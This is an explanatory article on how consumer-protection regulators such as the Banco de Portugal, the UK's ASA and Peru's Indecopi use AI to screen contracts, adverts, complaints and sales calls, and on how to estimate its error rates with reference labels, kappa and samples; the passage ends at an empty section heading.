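# How regulators check AI that reads contracts, advertisements and complaints

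## What regulators use AI to read, and what can go wrong

Consumer protection regulators receive draft contracts from lenders and complaints and questions from the public, and firms publish advertisements faster than any office can follow. Some regulators now use artificial intelligence (AI) for the first reading, and their staff check some or all of the results. The Banco de Portugal, the central bank and the supervisor of how Portuguese banks treat their customers, set out early to do this for almost everything it receives. In May 2021 a member of its board presented the plans at a workshop of the country's financial supervisors. The presentation, *Inteligência Artificial* (Rosalino, 2021), listed two ideas the bank was already adopting: validating draft credit contracts, and automatically classifying and answering information requests. It listed validating advertisements among the next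 experiments.

The Banco de Portugal's *Banking Conduct Supervision Report 2019* (2020) mentions tools for checking draft credit agreements, collecting information from social networks and automating responses to requests, all under development with the bank's Innovation Laboratory. In 2023 the bank launched Alya, a single platform for analysing documents, messages, sound and images. *Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), an article in the trade publication Central Banking about an award to the bank, reports that Alya sorted customers' messages and suggested replies to staff, that it had started on complaints that year, and that the advertising check was still in development. By December 2024 the platform had processed more than 160,000 documents that year, according to *ALYA AI @ Banco de Portugal* (Carvalho, 2024). The only figure for quality comes from Filipa Lima, deputy director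 of information systems at the bank, who put the model's accuracy at 70% for classifying and answering requests.

Supervisors elsewhere in the EU also use such software, which they call "suptech" (supervisory technology). Two Banco de Portugal lawyers, writing in the bank's *Cadernos Jurídicos* (2023), cite a European Banking Authority count of 553 suptech tools at authorities in the EU. Of these, 216 were in operation and most of the others were pilots or ideas. The count covers every kind of supervision, so only some of the tools read text written by or for consumers. Most of the tools that read such text perform one of four tasks.

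Regulators check contracts by comparing the wording of a standard contract with the rules that apply to it, for instance to see whether a loan agreement tells the customer about the right to withdraw. The Banco de Portugal receives about 300 new drafts of consumer credit contracts a year and more than 1,000 changes to existing ones, and reading them by hand takes 24 to 48 months of staff time. These figures come from *Surveillance du marché pour la protection des consommateurs de services financiers* (2022), a case study by CGAP, a financial-inclusion partnership housed at the World Bank.

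Screening advertisements is similar, except that the regulator usually has to find the material first. A typical problem would be a social media post for a personal loan that shows a low monthly payment but leaves out the annual rate. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) runs a monitoring system for online advertising, and the Portuguese plans extend to video, audio and social media.

Sorting complaints means giving each one a label, such as "current account, refusal to close", so that it reaches the right team and enters the right statistics. The Banco de Portugal received 18,104 complaints within its remit in 2019, 18.7% more than in 2018.

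The last task is drafting or sending replies. When a bank customer asks about interest rates on savings accounts, Alya categorizes the message and gives a member of staff a proposed answer.

### From the file to the order

Under the Portuguese rules that CGAP describes, a lender must report a new or changed draft contract, such as one for a personal loan, 15 days before using it. Errors can already occur at this stage, called capture, because the lender may send nothing or send an outdated version. Such errors are hard to count, since a contract that never arrived isn't included in any later tally of what the AI got right and wrong.

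Next, software extracts the text. This is simple for a Word file, but a scan is an image, so another program has to recognise the letters. The Banco de Portugal stores drafts in whatever format they arrive, and its pilot of a contract tool excluded those that were scanned images. In systems that accept scans, a lost decimal point can turn 5.9% into 59%, and a table of fees can lose its columns. These errors then carry into every later step.

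The system now classifies the document, since personal loans and credit cards fall under different rules. If it chooses the wrong label, it applies the wrong list of checks to the contract, even if each check works correctly. The clause check then compares the contract's wording with each requirement. The bank's lawyers consider about 60 provisions in each manual analysis, and somebody has to restate those provisions in a form the software can apply. If that person leaves out an exception, the software repeats the mistake in every contract. The check may also pass a clause that grants a right in the approved words when another clause, ten pages later, takes that right away.

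When an item fails a check, the system flags it as possibly breaking a rule or needing attention. Many systems give each item a score and flag those above a set value, called the threshold. If the threshold is too high, doubtful contracts go unflagged, and if it is too low, staff get more warnings than they can handle. On a poorly designed dashboard, a check that crashed also looks the same as one that found nothing.

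A technician, a specialist on the regulator's staff, checks the AI's output and can overrule it. The technician may accept a wrong flag because it comes with a plausible explanation, or dismiss a correct one after a morning of false alarms. If the technician agrees that something is wrong, the regulator can reach a finding, which is its own conclusion that the contract breaks a rule. At this stage, the regulator may misread the law or how the clauses work together. The Banco de Portugal can then order the lender to change or delete the clause and file a replacement. It follows up on the order and can open administrative proceedings against a lender that does not comply. Even a correct finding does little good if the order refers to an old version, or if the lender fixes one contract and leaves the same clause in three others.

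Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that capture, extraction, classification and the clause check each pass on 95% of the real problems that reach them, and that their failures are unrelated. Then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81, so about 81 of every 100 problems would reach a technician. A supplier who tests only the clause check, on clean text of a known contract type, would report a detection rate of 95%.

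### Classifiers and language models

Two kinds of AI do most of this reading today, and they go wrong in different ways.

A text classifier learns from labelled examples. Staff gather thousands of past complaints, each labelled with a category by a person, and training adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. For a new complaint, the classifier computes a score for each category and returns the highest. Because the list of categories is fixed, complaints about a new type of payment fraud end up under an old category until somebody adds a new one, labels examples and retrains the model. The classifier also learns correlations in the old data. If nearly all past complaints about one bank concerned card fees, the bank's name alone can push the next complaint towards that category. The Banco de Portugal's *Cadernos Jurídicos* puts data quality, including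 bias, first in its list of suptech risks.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, needs no labelled complaints from the regulator because its developer has already trained it on an enormous quantity of general text, mainly to predict which words come next. The regulator writes an instruction, called a prompt, that contains the rule, the contract and a question such as "Does this contract state the right of withdrawal, and in which clause?", and the model generates an answer. If the rule changes, staff edit the prompt. This is convenient, but the model can make errors that a classifier cannot. It can cite a clause that the contract does not contain, give a different answer when somebody rewords the question, or apply the version of a rule that was common in its training text instead of the one in the prompt.

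The Portuguese contract pilot predates the second method and made little use of the first. Staff and a supplier wrote the legal requirements as explicit rules on a language-processing platform and planned to add machine learning later. By 2024 the bank was also experimenting with generative models in a prototype called Tilya, which combined Alya with a text-analysis tool from the Bundesbank, the German central bank.

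Neither method reliably signals when it has been given text it can't handle. A classifier typically converts its scores so that they add up to 1 across the categories, even if the text is garbled or the complaint is about a product that wasn't in its training data. A score of 0.97 therefore means that one category scored far higher than the others on the list. It means a 97% chance of being right only if somebody has compared such scores with checked answers and found that they agree. A language model writes equally fluent sentences whether the content is right or wrong, because its training rewarded fluency. Staff can ask it how sure it is, but the reply is also generated text and needs to be tested against checked answers too.

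### Counting the errors

A system's error rate depends on which errors one counts. The table gives invented figures for a system that has screened 1,000 advertisements.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Breaks no rule | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 60 compliant advertisements that the system flagged are false positives, and the 10 rule-breaking ones it missed are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all items that have the problem, here 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%.

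Precision is the share of flagged items that really have the problem, here 40 ÷ 100 = 40%. A technician who checks all 100 flags will find 60 unfounded. Recall is the share of items with the problem that the system flagged, here 40 ÷ 50 = 80%. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally raises recall but lowers precision, because the system flags more of the bad advertisements and also more of the good ones.

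Suppliers and officials like to quote accuracy, the share of all items that the system treated correctly, but it can mislead badly. Here it is (40 + 890) ÷ 1,000 = 93%. Software that never flagged anything would score higher, at 95%, because it would be right about all 950 harmless advertisements. That comparison does not apply to the 70% that Lima gave Central Banking, which concerns a different task with many categories and a reply at the end. But because that figure combines labels and replies, it does not show which were wrong more often, or whether a typical error was a harmless near miss or misinformed a customer about a right.

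Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that break a rule, even when the system's recall stays at 80% and it still flags 60 out of every 950 harmless items (about 6.3%). If 10 of 1,000 advertisements break a rule, the system flags 8 of them and about 63 of the other 990, so its precision is 8 ÷ 71, or 11%. If 200 of the 1,000 break a rule, it flags 160 of them and about 51 harmless ones, and precision rises to 160 ÷ 211, or 76%. A tool that did well in a trial on notorious offenders can therefore be much less precise when the regulator applies it to the whole market.

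The same measures work for sorting complaints when applied to each category separately. A mortgage complaint filed under "credit cards" is a false negative for mortgages and a false positive for credit cards. The measures work less well for replies, because a reply can be correct in every sentence and still not answer the question.

A technician sees the false positives, and within a week everybody in the office knows about them. The false negatives go unnoticed because they are among the 900 advertisements that nobody opened. Filling in the table requires a reference answer for each item to score the AI's output against, and experts usually have to supply these answers.

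### What follows from an output

In the example, the system produced 100 flags, and 40 of them were justified. An annual report that announced "100 breaches detected by AI" would overstate the number of breaches by a factor of two and a half. This mistake can easily happen. The Portuguese pilot's dashboard let staff produce reports on the main instances of non-compliance by contract, product or type of provider, but such a report counts flags until a lawyer has read the clauses. Orders and proceedings against a lender need a finding. The absence of a flag has no legal weight either. Lenders can use a draft without the Banco de Portugal's approval, and the Banco de Portugal analyses drafts when its supervision plan provides for it, so a clause that the tool misses can stay in customers' contracts for a long time.

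It matters just as much whether an output goes to staff as advice or takes effect by itself. Alya's suggested replies are advice. So is its work in supervision, where it detects risk patterns and unusual behaviour and supports decisions, according to Francisca Guedes de Oliveira, the board member responsible, in the Banco de Portugal's *Relatório de Supervisão Comportamental 2024* (2025). But the bank's public website also offers a chatbot built on generative AI. According to the bank's *Virtual assistant* page, the chatbot gives "fully automated" information on retail banking, and the bank accepts no liability for damage caused by errors in its answers. Customers can instead submit a form, and the bank's *Requests for information* page states that these requests are "examined individually". If the AI gets the same question wrong on both routes, a member of staff can catch the mistake in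 the reply to the form, but the chatbot's customer receives it within seconds.

A tool meant to advise can end up making decisions without anybody choosing that. The bank's own lawyers warn of "excessive delegation", the temptation to let a tool perform a supervisor's function exclusively or almost exclusively, and replies to complaints are among their examples. The word "almost" covers cases such as an employee who approves 200 suggested replies in an hour. The employee is still formally in charge, but the AI has written the answer for most of those customers. Screening tools make some decisions from the start. A tool that flags advertisements for a technician only advises on the 100 it flags, but it in effect decides on the other 900, because nobody else will look at them.

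## Who decides what the right answer is

The table of 1,000 invented advertisements depended on knowing which 50 broke a rule. In practice, a person has to supply the reference answer (which engineers also call ground truth or a gold label) for every advertisement, and people make mistakes.

Mistakes in the reference answers distort a tool's measured error rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool flags exactly the 50 bad advertisements in a set of 1,000, while the expert who supplies the reference answers is wrong 4% of the time. The expert clears 2 of the 50 bad advertisements and wrongly rejects 38 of the 950 harmless ones, so 86 advertisements are labelled "breaks a rule". The tool flagged only 48 of those 86, so its measured recall is 56%, although it missed no bad advertisements. Mistakes in the reference answers can also make a tool look better than it is. If the expert and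 the tool misread a clause in the same way, the tool's wrong answer counts as correct.

Regulators can take reference answers from past decisions, from one expert, from the majority of several experts or from rulings after an appeal.

### Past decisions

Past decisions are the easiest source of right answers because they already exist, and they carry the regulator's authority. For the Banco de Portugal, they would include its orders to lenders to change a clause. But past decisions aren't a representative sample of cases. The Irish ASA, a separate body from the UK regulator of the same name, received 915 complaints about 756 advertisements in 2025. Its complaints council formally considered 63 advertisements and found 53 of them in breach, according to the trade news site Adworld. In a test set of those 63, 84% would be breaches, a higher share than anyone would expect in ordinary advertising.

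It isn't safe to count the remaining cases as compliant either. The UK's ASA reports that in 2025 it resolved over 40,000 complaints and helped get 22,383 advertisements amended or removed. It published only 280 rulings in 2024, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. At that rate, most of the amended or removed advertisements had no published ruling on whether they broke a rule.

Researchers call this problem label indeterminacy. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), a study of patients after cardiac arrest, defines it as a situation where some true answers can't be known and every way of filling them in rests on assumptions nobody can check. Court records have the same gap, because nobody can know whether a defendant held in jail before trial would have skipped the hearing if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared several methods of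 labelling such defendants and found that the choice of method could affect the results as much as the choice of model, or more.

Past decisions also reflect old rules and old mistakes, so a tool that repeats an error the office made for years is scored as correct. For complaints, the category on file may be one the consumer picked on a form, which records how the consumer saw the problem.

### One expert or several

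A regulator can instead ask one of its specialists to label a new batch of items. This is quick, but every error rate then depends on that person's threshold for applying a label. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far two such thresholds can differ. Two legally trained annotators read 1,015 passages from French court decisions, each paired with an article of the Civil Code, and judged whether the court had applied the article without naming it. The first annotator said yes for 50% of the pairs and the second for 67%. They gave the same answer for 66.6% of the pairs.

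A third expert settled the 339 disputes and sided with the first annotator in 73.5% of them. A tool that reproduced the final labels perfectly would therefore have scored about 91% against the first annotator alone and about 75% against the second. These were unusually hard cases, because the researchers had kept only pairs that an AI model had already accepted. In a control sample of 100 pairs that the model had rejected, the two annotators disagreed on two. One expert may be enough where nearly all the cases are clear, but the regulator can only find out how many are clear by having a second expert label some of them.

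Taking the majority view of three experts removes some individual mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time (an invented figure) and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% of cases. The gain disappears if all three learned the same misreading from the same manual. A majority label also doesn't show how close the vote was. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts read each text and scored from 1 to 5 how likely it was to comply with an article of the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was moderate, "though too low for drawing strong conclusions". An average of the three scores would not show this disagreement.

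### Rulings after an appeal

An appeal may test whether a decision was defensible rather than whether it was right, though an appeal ruling seems to outrank all of these. Advertisers and complainants in the UK can ask an Independent Reviewer to review a decision by the ASA Council, whose twelve members decide cases. According to the ASA's *2025 Independent Reviewer's report*, the reviewer considers whether the ruling was irrational, the procedure was unfair or important new information has come up. She does not substitute her own judgement for the Council's. A decision that survives review is therefore defensible, but a different decision might have been too.

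There are also very few such rulings. The reviewer received 16 requests in 2025. By the time of the report, the Council had reversed no decisions and two cases were still in progress. Phillips's *2024 Independent Reviewers report* lists 18 requests for 2024 and 33 for 2023, again with no reversals, although some investigations were reopened.

A reference set that stores only "breach" or "no breach" leaves out the regulator's reasoning, which can change even when the outcome does not. In a 2025 case, the ASA had upheld a complaint about the food company Zoe, which had advertised a supplement with the words "No ultra-processed pills". The reviewer found the reasoning substantially flawed. After a new investigation, the ASA upheld the complaint again and explained more fully what consumers would expect. The label would still be "breach", but a tool that copied the original reasoning would now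 give grounds that the ASA has replaced.

Some appeal bodies do decide the case afresh. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) studied one, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which can depart from the judgments of the court's seven-judge Chambers. They trained models to predict whether the court would find a violation of the right to a fair trial, and scored them on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 100 (perfect), with negative scores for results worse than guessing. Models trained on Chamber judgments scored 14 on later Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Models trained only on Grand Chamber cases, weighted to make up for their unusual selection, scored 1 on the Chamber cases and 23 on the Grand Chamber cases, so each group did better on the kind of judgment it was trained on. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because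 the Grand Chamber test had only 34 cases and the scores varied widely between runs. But a regulator that mixed first decisions and appeal rulings in one reference set would be scoring its tool against two different authorities.

### Building a reference set

Most regulators will have to label items themselves, starting with written coding rules that define each label, give examples and cover awkward cases in advance. For a study of online advertising described in its *Pulse Report* (2026), the ASA worked with its own specialists to list eight types of environmental claim, including claims about packaging and carbon emissions. Several hotels in the data had "Eco" in their names, and a labeller needs to know whether a name counts as a claim. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a project that labels climate claims, has a rule that a text mentioning a false narrative only to question it does not count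 as an example of that narrative.

Two or more people then label the same items without seeing one another's answers or the AI's output. People tend to favour an answer that has been suggested to them, so if they see the AI's output, the reference set will partly reflect the AI's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, some of whom saw a language model's suggestions. When the researchers scored models against labels made with those suggestions, F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. A regulator that saves time by letting staff approve the AI's labels, then tests the AI against those labels, will get a similarly inflated score.

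The office should measure agreement before the labellers discuss their answers. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reports that many studies of legal texts use a single labeller or publish no agreement figure.

Somebody then has to settle the disputes. In *ClimateCheck 2026*, 16.6% of claims needed adjudication, and the two people who did it had not labelled any claims, so they had no earlier answers of their own to defend. In *Mining Legal Arguments*, a senior colleague settled disputes but could choose only from the labels already proposed, so at least two people backed every final label. Recording why people disagreed also helps. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a haematologist sorted disagreements about patients' records into types, such as different wording for the same answer, different levels of detail and conclusions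 that would change the treatment. A regulator can ignore differences in wording, but a dispute about what a rule requires usually means that the coding rules need another sentence.

Adjudicators are also fallible. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in chatbots' medical answers, sent some items to two adjudicators and found low agreement between them. It treats adjudication as one more view of the data rather than as the truth. A regulator could check for the same problem by sending a sample of disputes to a second adjudicator.

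Finally, the office sets aside some of the labelled examples and does not use them to tune the system. A prompt that has been revised until it handles certain examples well is partly fitted to them, so its score on them is too high. If the office revises the prompt again after seeing the results on the held-out examples, those become tuning material too and it needs new ones. The ASA refined its prompts on 448 labelled advertisements and tested the system on a separate set. It estimates precision at 87% and recall at 63% on that set, but does not say how large the set is, how many people labelled it or how often they agreed.

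### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items to which two people gave the same label, is misleading when one label dominates. Two people who answer "no breach" to nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads the advertisements. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, pₑ, is how often the two would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for less agreement than chance.

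Suppose that two experts label 100 advertisements, with these invented results:

| | Expert B: misleading | Expert B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A: misleading | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Expert A: acceptable | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The experts agree on 1 + 89 = 90 advertisements, so pₒ = 0.90. Each calls 6% misleading and 94% acceptable, so pₑ = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.887. Then κ = (0.90 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. The low value reflects a real problem, because the experts agree on only one of the 11 advertisements that at least one of them considers misleading.

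The same 90% agreement can produce a high kappa if people use the labels more evenly. For *RegDivergence-101* (2026), two people compared 101 pairs of regulatory texts using three labels. They agreed on 90% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.85, which implies that they would have agreed on only about a third by chance.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction. In the French control sample of 100 rejected pairs, one annotator said no to all of them and the other said no to 98. Raw agreement was 98%, but chance agreement was also 98%, so kappa was exactly 0. The score was low because the sample contained almost nothing to disagree about, not because the annotators were unreliable. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and the remedy is to publish the whole table of answers along with kappa.

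### A validation with three blind raters

*Jawboning the Fed* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, October 2026) follows many of these steps. It studies whether politicians' public pressure on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, moves financial markets. Its authors are researchers, not a regulator. One is a doctoral candidate and two are economists at the Central Bank of Malta, who give their own views. But their task, sorting short texts into a few categories, is close to what a complaints office does.

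Three language models read Reuters articles and voted on whether each event pressed the Fed for lower interest rates ("dovish"), for higher rates ("hawkish") or for neither. To check the votes, the researchers drew a stratified sample of 250 events, about a third of those the models had classified. They chose 100 events that the models had called dovish, 75 hawkish and 75 not relevant, because a simple random sample would have contained few hawkish events. Three master's students in economics labelled all 250, each in a different random order and for at most two hours a day. The students did not see the models' answers or one another's.

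The students' majority matched the models' majority on 78.8% of events, or 81% after weighting the groups by their true size, and kappa was 0.68. In 45 of the 51 mismatches, the models found pressure where most of the students saw none, and only one mismatch was between dovish and hawkish. The students agreed with one another less than the models did. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was about 0.5 for the students and 0.74 for the models, though the models may share errors because their training data overlap. Baretti and her co-authors therefore call the students' majority the "best available proxy" for the truth rather than ground truth.

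The researchers left out ten events on which the students split three ways, because they had no principled way to break the tie. They warn that keeping only the events on which at least two raters agree selects easier cases, "mechanically inflating accuracy". The effect here was small, since the unweighted figure would have fallen from 78.8% to 75.6% if the models had been wrong about all ten. As a further check, the researchers compared every student with every model, including on events without a majority, and found agreement of about 63% to 75%. That is lower than the headline figure partly because a single student is a less reliable standard than three.

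A more important limitation for a regulator is that the comparison can't detect errors in the instructions, because the students and the models worked from the same ones. One instruction was to treat criticism of the Fed during high inflation as hawkish if the direction was otherwise unclear. If that instruction is wrong, students and models will make the same mistake, and their matching labels will count as correct. A regulator whose coding rules misstate the law has the same problem, so a lawyer should check the rules separately from the labels.

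### Does "eco-friendly" mislead?

Two experts at the regulator could disagree about an invented advertisement that reads "Eco-friendly washing powder, now in a recycled box." One might label it misleading because the seller claims that the powder does no harm but offers no proof. The other might label it acceptable because shoppers will connect "eco-friendly" with the box. In late 2025, the ASA's system flagged about 10,000 advertisements that used "eco-friendly" or a variant.

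A better coding rule can remove part of the disagreement. When the ASA considered "Eco nappies" from the company Kit & Kin, it took "eco" to mean that the product did no environmental harm over its whole life cycle, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. The ASA added in its ruling that such absolute claims need "a high level of substantiation". Mills & Reeve's *ASA upholds complaints relating to ads for sustainable carpets* reports that the ASA applied a similar standard to "eco-friendly" wool carpets in February 2025. It found the claim misleading because the seller's evidence did not cover the full life cycle, including the plastic backing. The regulator could write this reading of "eco" into its coding rules, but the experts could still argue about whether the recycled box narrows the claim. UNIQLO had a similar dispute with the ASA over fleeces advertised with the words "Recycled Materials".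 The retailer thought consumers would expect a meaningful share of recycled material, but the ASA ruled that the advertisement suggested the products were made entirely from it, as Gordons' *ASA ruling on clothes retailer* (2026) reports.

An advertisement alone can't show whether the seller has evidence for its claims, because that evidence is in the seller's files. Experts who label only the text have to guess, and so does the AI. The ASA used its system only to identify whether an advertisement contains an environmental claim and of what type, without judging compliance. Borderline cases were still difficult. The system found 93% of advertisements with the words "plastic free", but 63% of those with any environmental claim, and the ASA notes that experts may not agree on whether a word like "ethical" is an environmental claim.

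Experts will still disagree about some cases even with good rules and full evidence, and one can argue that a tool can't make an error in those cases. If the right answer is what competent experts would conclude, and they are split, there is no right answer for the tool to miss. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) contains a version of this argument. Its annotators judged whether pairs of sentences had the same legal meaning and agreed only 26% of the time, which the researchers call "not problematic" because it reflects the complexity of the task. The argument gets some support from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that legal concepts have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra in which their application is uncertain. Floro and colleagues suggest that many of their disputed passages may lie in the penumbra.

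Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, replied to sceptics that even hard cases have a right answer, which proper interpretation can find. A regulator doesn't have to settle that debate, because it has to decide either way. If it does nothing about the washing powder, the claim stays in circulation. If one technician makes a company withdraw "eco-friendly" while another lets a competitor keep it on the same evidence, the regulator is treating like cases differently. So it has to adopt a position, and it can then count departures from that position as errors, even in the penumbra. The count measures consistency with the regulator's policy, which may itself be wrong.

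Disagreement between experts still matters for how regulators report error rates. The best combination of models that Floro and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 8.4% of the negative cases on which the two annotators had agreed, and 14.3% of those on which they had disagreed. The models were no less confident on the disputed cases. The overall rate was 11.7%, and dropping the disputed cases would have cut it to 8.4% without changing any of the models' answers. A regulator should keep each expert's original label beside the final one and publish separate error rates for agreed and disputed cases.

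The people who answer for a regulator's decisions, such as the ASA Council, should set its position rather than leaving it to a supplier's annotators or whoever wrote the prompt. When the Council changes its reading of "eco-friendly", staff need to amend the coding rules, relabel the affected advertisements and score the tool again.

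## How error rates are estimated from samples

Experts with good coding rules can label a few hundred items in a week or two, but a screening tool may process hundreds of thousands, so a regulator must estimate the tool's error rates from a sample. The quality of the estimate depends on how staff choose the items and how many they check, and even a good estimate goes out of date.

### Flagged and unflagged items

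Precision is easier to estimate than recall because technicians already check the flagged items. Recall also depends on the problems the tool missed, so the office needs people to check a random sample of unflagged items as carefully as they check the flagged ones.

Suppose a tool has screened 100,000 advertisements and flagged 10,000. Staff check 400 of the flagged advertisements at random and find 160 real problems, so precision is about 40%. They also check 400 of the 90,000 unflagged advertisements and find 4 real problems, or 1%. At those rates, the tool caught about 4,000 problems and missed about 900, so recall is 4,000 ÷ 4,900, or about 82%.

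The two estimates took the same effort, but the recall estimate is much less certain. With 400 flags checked, true precision probably lies between 35% and 45%. The estimate of misses rests on four advertisements, and another random draw could easily have turned up two or seven. The true number of misses probably lies between 350 and 2,300, which puts recall between about 64% and 92%. An office that wants to know its recall should therefore spend more of its checking time on unflagged items, even though nearly all of them will be harmless. Mixing the two samples before anyone reads them keeps the readers from knowing which advertisements the tool flagged.

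### Random, stratified and purposive samples

In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance of selection. Staff number the items, and a program picks numbers at random. The first 400 complaints of the month are not a random sample and may not be representative. If a bank's payment system failed on the second day, for example, many of them could be about that failure.

A stratified sample divides the items into groups and draws at random from each. This lets the office check more items where it expects errors, for example among advertisements that scored just below the threshold for flagging. Suppose that 10,000 of the 90,000 unflagged advertisements scored close to the threshold and 80,000 scored far below it (again invented figures). Staff check 200 from each group and find 8 misses in the first and 1 in the second. That suggests about 400 misses in the first group (4% of 10,000)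 and about 400 in the second (0.5% of 80,000), or about 800 in total. Applying the combined rate of 9 in 400 to all 90,000 would give about 2,000. The office has to weight each group by its true size, as the researchers who sorted news about the Federal Reserve did.

In a purposive sample, people choose items for a reason, such as a suspicion or a recent complaint. Indecopi, Peru's competition and consumer protection agency, used one to check whether a company's website and social media offered working channels for complaints. *Resolución Final 011-2026/CC3* (2026) records 18 remote checks on three days in 2024 and calls them a non-probability sample. Such checks can prove that a channel failed on a given day, but they can't show how often it fails, because nobody knows how the chosen moments differ from the rest. Checking more moments chosen in the same way would not solve this problem.

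### Indecopi's sample of bank calls

Peru's consumer code prohibits sales calls to people who have not consented to them. To investigate the bank BBVA Perú, the regulator Indecopi asked it for recordings of the calls it made to offer products during three periods of about two weeks each in early 2024, and the bank supplied 569,401. Milagros Pozo, Indecopi's director of enforcement, explains the screening in La República's *Indecopi usó la IA para detectar más de 330.000 llamadas spam*. Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, transcribed the calls, and a program searched the transcripts for typical sales phrases such as "te llamo para ofrecerte" (I'm calling to offer you). The program flagged 330,934 calls to 243,527 consumers.

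According to Indecopi's *Resolución Final N.º 083-2025/CC3* (2025), the decision that fined the bank, the agency kept only the earliest call to each consumer, which left 243,527 calls. It then drew a simple random sample of 385 calls from each period, 1,155 in all. Staff reviewed these calls and judged 1,130 to be promotional. Of the other 25, 12 concerned a product the customer had already taken, 9 were cut short by the customer, and 4 contained no offer.

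The estimated precision is 1,130 ÷ 1,155 = 97.8%. Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval shows how different it could be. Edwin Wilson published a reliable one in 1927:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of items checked, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.978 and n = 1,155, the interval runs from 96.8% to 98.5%. If Indecopi repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true precision.

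Textbooks often give a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works well enough here but fails in small samples or for rates near 0% or 100%. For 42 correct answers out of 43, it gives an upper limit of 102%. Neither formula can be used without n, which is missing for the ASA's 63% recall on environmental claims. If the ASA's test set contained 100 advertisements with such claims, the interval would be about 53% to 72%. With 1,000, it would be about 60% to 66%.

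### From the sample to all the calls

In Indecopi's sample, 2.2% of the flags were wrong. At that rate, about 7,200 of the 330,934 flagged calls were not sales calls, with an interval of roughly 4,900 to 10,500. This estimate assumes that repeat calls were wrongly flagged as often as first calls, because 87,407 of the flagged calls were repeats and the sample contained none. A second or third call may be more likely to be about a product the customer has already taken, which was the most common cause of a wrong flag. For the 243,527 first calls alone, the estimate is about 5,300 wrong flags, with an interval of 3,600 to 7,700.

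Even that figure is approximate, because the agency checked 385 calls from each period, although the January period had 98,483 first calls and the April period only 57,174. Indecopi gives only a total of 25 errors for the three periods, so outsiders cannot weight the errors by the number of calls in each period. The effect is limited, since the weighted rate would be 2.6% if all 25 errors had occurred in the January period and 1.5% if all had occurred in the April period.

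The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes. BBVA said that it had found more than 100 faulty transcripts and asked for a complete manual review. Indecopi accepted that the software made some errors but refused, because its staff had already reviewed the sample and the errors had not affected the check on consent. The agency also defended Whisper with published accuracy figures, but it wrongly converted a word error rate of 7.7% into an accuracy of 97.3% instead of 92.3%. Neither that figure nor the other one it cited, an error rate of 2.7%, came from BBVA's recordings, so they can't replace a check of the calls in question.

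The sample provides no information about the 238,467 calls that the program did not flag. These would include sales calls in which the seller used unusual words or Whisper garbled what the seller said. If the bank supplied only sales calls, as Indecopi had asked, nearly all the unflagged calls were sales calls too, and the program's recall was about 58%. If the unflagged calls were all wrong numbers and voicemail greetings, recall was 100%. The decision's account of the method includes no check that would narrow this range, although a random sample of 300 unflagged calls would have done so.

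The request to the bank also makes the 97.8% precision less impressive. If almost every recording was a sales call, a program that flagged calls at random would have had similar precision.

These gaps matter little in the case against BBVA, because missed calls reduce the number of violations the agency can count, which benefits the bank. The gaps would matter if Indecopi wanted to claim that its tool finds most unwanted sales calls, or used the tool to decide which companies not to investigate.

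### How many items to check

Estimating an error rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires a sample of 385. The standard calculation is 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384.2, rounded up. It uses a rate of 50% (the two values of 0.5) because that rate requires the largest sample, so 385 is enough whatever the true rate is.

BBVA objected that the agency had used the same sample size for periods with very different numbers of calls. The objection is weak for each period alone, because precision depends almost entirely on how many calls staff check, whatever the total. For the period with 57,174 calls, an exact calculation reduces the required sample only from 385 to 382. The objection is stronger when the periods are combined, because the smallest one then gets too much weight.

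Indecopi's technical secretariat later reduced the 1,155 calls to a single sample of 385, divided among the periods in proportion to their size. It said it wanted to use the same design for every company under investigation for this conduct. The bank could not prove prior consent for 215 of the 385 calls, or 55.8%. Applying that rate to the 243,527 first calls gives an estimate of 135,996 calls without consent, compared with 142,144 under the original design. The agency used the lower estimate to set a fine of about 1.5 million soles.

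The 95% interval around 55.8% runs from about 51% to 61%, or from 124,000 to 148,000 calls. Both estimates fall well inside it, so the difference of 6,148 calls does not support BBVA's argument that the method was faulty. A better criticism would have been that the agency discarded two-thirds of the calls it had already checked. It could have kept all 1,155, weighted the periods by size and had a margin of error of about 3 percentage points instead of 5.

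### When the sample contains no errors

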